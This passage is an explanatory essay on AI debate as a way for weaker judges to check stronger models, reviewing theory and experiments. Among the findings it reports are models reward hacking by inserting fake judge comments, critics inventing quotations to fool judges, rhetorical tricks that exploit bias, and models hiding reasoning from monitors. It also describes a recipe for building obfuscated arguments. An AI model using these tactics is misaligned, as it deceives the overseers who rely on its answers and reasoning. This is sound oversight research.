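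Using a different model as a check may help more. When Han and colleagues took Qnt-Arg's starting estimate from a second model instead of DeepSeek, accuracy rose from 75.3 to 78.4 per cent. But the second model alone was also 2.6 points more accurate than DeepSeek, so most of the gain may have come from its higher accuracy rather than from its being a different model. How well one model can check another depends on how often both are wrong about the same argument, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracy scores.

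## Checking open-ended arguments made by AI systems

A model that reviews another model's argument may overlook the same flaws, and it has no particular reason to look hard for them. AI debate gives the reviewer a reason, because two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks one winner. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for training AI systems on questions that people can't check unaided. The winner gets the reward in training, so if honest arguments usually win, the systems should learn to argue honestly.

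The proposal depends on the claim that, in debates, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues don't assume this holds everywhere, and say that only experiments can settle whether it does for a particular kind of question.

### Following one branch

"AI safety via debate" first gives the example of two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debating where someone should go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska, and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer, the judge only has to decide whether Bob is right about the passport service. A full argument map would also cover the beaches and the weather, but in this debate each side must answer the last point, and a debater who switches to a new argument loses.

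When both debaters are strong, one branch can still be good evidence about the whole tree, because Alice would have attacked another branch if she had a better objection there. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, where a beginner who can't evaluate an expert's moves can still count the score at the end.

The descent is easiest to follow in a small version of another of their examples, counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are actually 25.

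1. Alice has to split her total. She says that 15 of the primes are between 1 and 50 and 11 are between 51 and 100. Bob knows that the second figure is one too high and challenges it.
2. Alice splits the 11 into 6 between 51 and 75 and 5 between 76 and 100. Bob challenges the 5.
3. After five more splits, Alice is defending the claim that 99 is prime. The judge sees that 99 is 9 × 11, and Bob wins.

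The judge has checked seven additions and one number instead of 100 numbers. For up to a million numbers, 20 splits would be enough.

Irving and colleagues prove that a judge with a limited (polynomial) amount of time can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE by hearing two perfect debaters argue. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. If the same judge hears only one side, the judge can check answers to problems in NP, a much smaller class whose "yes" answers are quick to verify.

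Irving and colleagues also tried a simple debate in which two programs showed a judge individual pixels from a picture of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 per cent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 per cent with four. The debaters could choose which pixels to show but couldn't lie about them. The researchers note that debate needs evidence of this sort, since nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if neither side can show the coin.

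### When the opponent can't find the flaw

Bob won the argument about primes because he knew the true count for every range. In Irving and colleagues' theorem, the debaters have unlimited computation, which real AI systems don't have. Suppose an AI system gives the council a 1,000-step analysis showing that the bridge is safe for lorries, and one step is wrong. If the opponent knows which step is wrong, it can lead the judge there in ten rounds of halving. If the opponent knows only that the conclusion is wrong, it has to guess which half to challenge each time. Its chance of reaching the bad step is then about 1 in 1,000, the same as if the judge had picked a step at random. The council would have to check 950 random steps to have a 95 per cent chance of finding the error.

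In 2020, *Debate update*, by Barnes and Christiano, reported this problem in experiments with human debaters and judges. The debaters argued about physics questions, such as what happens to a ball on a string. Dishonest debaters at first used familiar tricks, such as making an ambiguous statement and choosing its meaning later, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. To prevent that trick, they let the opponent question a copy of the debater that didn't know how the debate had continued. AI systems, unlike human advocates, are easy to copy in this way.

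They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a false conclusion in which neither the judge nor the opponent can find the flawed step. The person making it may not know where the flaw is either. Barnes and Christiano describe a simple recipe for making one:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Choose a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and about 50 per cent likely to be true if it is wrong.
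3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer, then repeat the process with further claims.

If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, ten of them will all be true only once in 1,024 tries. The debater has therefore almost certainly included a false claim, which can be used to support nearly any conclusion. But each claim looks like something an honest expert might say.

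Rejecting every argument that probably contains a mistake could mean rejecting honest arguments too. If an argument needs 100 independent steps and each is 99 per cent likely to be right, there is only a 37 per cent chance that all of them are right. Two of the honest arguments in the experiments already had about 30 claims each when the debaters had written out less than half of each one. To side with the honest debater on the final claims, a judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident, which Barnes and Christiano think is probably unreasonable.

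They conclude that debate can support an argument only if the argument is short enough to search for mistakes or would still hold despite a few of them. An expert may be right to feel 90 per cent sure of something without being able to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step.

### Making the other side find the error

One solution is to design debates that an honest system can win with a realistic amount of computation, as Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) did in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impossible, because a computation that is short for an AI system can become far too long when every step has to make sense to a person.

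*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) brings back the short cut but changes what each side does. Alice, the prover, still breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, now gives each smaller claim a probability and no longer has to say which is false. Alice picks one of his figures and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues with that claim until it reaches something a person can judge. Alice gains if she was right about the direction of Bob's error, and she gains more the larger the error. Along the way, she can also gain by showing that Bob's figures contradict each other.

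Suppose Alice has split a false claim into ten parts, one of which is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. In the older kind of debate, Bob had to guess the wrong part, and he would usually lose. Now he can say that each part is 90 per cent likely to be true but that they aren't all true together. Alice then has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong. She will probably pick a true part, where Bob's figure is only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the flaw among ten smaller claims in the next round, his error is at most one point, so she gains almost nothing by hiding it.

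Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two guarantees. An honest estimator can, on average, hold a dishonest prover to a low score without much more computation than the prover uses, even if the prover's argument is obfuscated. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it can answer every smaller question that might come up and its argument is stable. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each part has a chance of at most ε of being wrong,

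P(the conclusion is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε.

A low ρ means that the argument can survive some mistakes. Suppose a claim about a drug needs the support of most of 12 studies, and eight support it. If two of those eight, picked at random, were always flawed, each would have a 25 per cent chance of being flawed but the majority would always be lost, so ρ is 4. For an argument that needs all of its 100 parts, ρ is 100, because if one part, picked at random, is always wrong, each part has only a 1 per cent chance of being wrong but the conclusion always fails.

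The protocol rejects all unstable arguments, even correct ones, because it can't tell which are correct. This is sensible for safety, but it could rule out much of what people want from a powerful AI system. The protocol would reject even the correct version of the 1,000-step bridge analysis if any single mistake could reverse its conclusion. The council might still accept a different analysis of the bridge that combined several independent inspections, because the honest prover needs only one stable argument.

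The theorem's bounds are also discouraging. With five levels of splitting and ρ equal to 4, an honest prover is guaranteed an average score of only 1/4⁶, or about 0.0002, although the last round alone is worth up to 1. Training noise could easily obscure a reward that small. The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2³𐞥, where q is the number of parts per split, so going from two parts to ten multiplies that factor by about 17 million. These are worst-case bounds, and actual training may do better.

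The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three other researchers found and fixed the error and became co-authors of the July 2026 revision. Even with a correct theorem, a debate may be able to certify an answer that no model can be trained to produce, as *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out.

### Judges who lack information and judges who lack skill

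Experiments with judges usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one consultant argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. In the early experiments, the judge answered questions about a long passage that only the debaters could read. Julian Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that people judged more accurately after a debate between humans than after a consultancy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that many of the mistakes under consultancy happened because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

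In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between strong language models helped weaker judges, and that more persuasive debaters led to more accurate verdicts. But the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage being debated, so much of the benefit seems to have come from debaters finding the right quotation. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues gave weak models whole problems in mathematics, coding and logic. These judges lacked skill rather than information, and they didn't consistently do better with debate than when they answered alone.

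Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps a judge who lacks skill. One model solved a problem and defended its answer. A critic, a copy of the same model, could agree or disagree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. In the comparison condition, the first model argued for its answer without a critic. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 reasoning test.

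| Problems | Debaters | Judge | Change in judge's F1 from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Visual puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Visual puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

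Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what the critic said. With a critic, the judge gpt-oss-20B mostly summarised what the two sides had said instead of checking it. In a sample of its correct verdicts, it had worked through the problem itself 67 to 82 per cent of the time without a critic, but only 16 to 31 per cent with one. Elasky and colleagues accept that five pairs of models are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could easily test for both conditions before relying on debate.

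Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. This is convenient because a single critique takes few resources. But the judges could also see the whole problem and the whole answer, so the experiment offers little support for the descent through a tree, which is supposed to let debate handle arguments too large for the judge to read.

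The best recent evidence on human judges comes from Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. Their 507 participants judged claims about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. In each debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims, each taking three turns of at most 100 words.

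Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while consultancy left it about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 per cent after). The debate result is statistically significant, but the participants started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so switching to random guesses would have produced more than half of the same improvement. It is fairer to compare the final scores, which differ by about nine points. Judging from the percentages, the groups probably had about 90 and 80 people, so a difference of that size could be due to chance.

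Combining several people's verdicts after the debate, with more weight for confident judges, gave the best result, 65.3 per cent. Having the judges discuss the debate with one another didn't help. Judges who said they were at least 85 per cent confident were right 75 per cent of the time, but only 28 per cent of judges were that confident. A developer could act only on confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert.

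Carro and colleagues got mixed results when language models judged the same debates. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3 to 79.0, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority often gave in to the majority, somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In panels of different models, they gave in more often when they were wrong, which fits the idea that reviewers are more useful when they don't share the same mistakes.

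### Debaters who learn to beat the judge

In Carro and colleagues' study, the debaters hadn't trained against their judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when one side uses rhetoric designed to exploit people's biases. Language models argued over who had committed the crime in short detective stories with known solutions. Both sides had the same facts and couldn't invent any. In most debates, one side also used jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy, or an early claim meant to anchor the judge's view.

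Among 369 people who each judged one debate, the tricks shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. A judge who would otherwise choose the right suspect 60 per cent of the time would do so only about 51 per cent of the time if the dishonest side used such tricks. The true shift could be anywhere from 3 to 14 points, and the study was too small to show which tricks worked. Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so a typical attempt at manipulation might have less effect. But nobody had trained these debaters to win, and debaters trained to win could well find tricks that work better.

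In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind did train debaters. They trained a Gemini model on hard mathematics problems and had a weaker, fixed model judge whether its answers were right. The researchers had the correct answers, which the judge never saw, so they could measure reward hacking. Here, reward hacking means that a model learns to get the judge to accept its answers instead of solving the problem.

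Without a critic, the model learned to put fake judge comments in its solutions. By the time training was 30 per cent complete, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and its verdicts got worse. Adding a critic largely stopped this. The model's best accuracy on new problems was 74.7 per cent with debate and 72.6 per cent without it, compared with 77.3 per cent for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training without debate and training on correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with a critic, but fell without one. On a task with no answer key, nobody would know when to stop training to avoid that fall.

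The critic also learned to fool the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, so the researchers limited it to 150 words. When they made the judge much weaker, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the first model had misread the problem. Letting the first model reply repaired much of the damage. Kenton and colleagues think fooling the judge is probably the normal result of debate training unless developers take measures like these. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, accuracy also rose while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

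One of Kenton and colleagues' smaller tests bears directly on whether lies are harder to defend than to refute. They trained a critic with access to the correct answers. It quickly learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. An honest debater who has found the flaw may still lose if the judge can't follow the explanation.

### The argument and the reasoning behind it

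Even a sound argument may not be the reason an AI system gave its answer. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, both debaters reasoned privately before writing, and the judge saw only the finished text. Barnes and Christiano point out that even honest debaters may reach a conclusion by intuition and then have to build a longer argument for someone who doesn't share that intuition.

Developers can often read a model's private reasoning, but this may become less useful. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the underlying study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

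According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. Earlier models could solve only problems that would take about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving a given topic out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models leave things out when nobody has asked them to.

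None of this matters for a proof in Lean. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is correct however Claude found it. It matters more for ordinary arguments, which can fail because the author left something out. Suppose an AI system tells the council that two gauges agree about the cracks, but doesn't mention that it noticed a technician had calibrated both against the same faulty standard. Every sentence in its argument could be true. An opponent with the same records could expose the omission in a single reply. But if the opponent missed it or had no access to the records, the judge could learn about it only from the system's reasoning, and only if the system had written that part down.

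### How debate compares with people's tools

In a debate, as in AI mapping, models structure the argument, but the judge can skip most of the map. If the 5,862 items on the Diablo Canyon map were arranged so that each claim split in two, a debate could get from the top to any single item in 13 steps. Debate requires additional computing and engineering from the developer. Kenton and colleagues needed more training steps with debate than without it, partly because half of the training went into the critic.

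Debate could supply a motive to find fault, which the Nimrod safety case lacked. An opponent rewarded for winning, with access to the maintenance records, could have cited the fleet's 40 fuel leaks a year to challenge the rating "improbable", and a judge with no engineering knowledge could have settled that point.

Many disputes don't come down to a point like that. A debate over the origin of Covid-19 might narrow to the probability that a leaked virus would first appear at the Wuhan market, and the judge would face the same question that divided Rootclaim's founder and Peter Miller. The judge would have the same difficulty if the councillors disagreed about how much risk to drivers is acceptable. Debate could find the source of the disagreement faster than a map, but the judge would still have to resolve it.

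The judge's accuracy on the last claim also limits the accuracy of the whole debate. Even the experts in the forced-choice study picked the more accurate of two short arguments only about three times in four. A well-chosen final claim should be easier to judge than a whole argument, though the honest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments often needed the judge to be 99 per cent sure. Random mistakes by the judge partly cancel out over the many debates used in training, but a consistent bias toward long or confident answers doesn't, and debaters will learn to exploit it.

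People who argue for a living adapt to their judges, and Rootclaim now shortens each round of its written challenges for much the same reason that Kenton and colleagues limited their critic's words. AI developers have an advantage because they can run thousands of debates on problems with known answers and see which tricks the debaters learn. This has worked for mathematics, code and puzzles. Kenton and colleagues say the most critical open question is whether the benefits carry over to tasks where nobody can check the answer, such as open-ended research or choices between competing values. On those tasks, scores would rise in the same way whether the judge was being fooled or being persuaded by good arguments.
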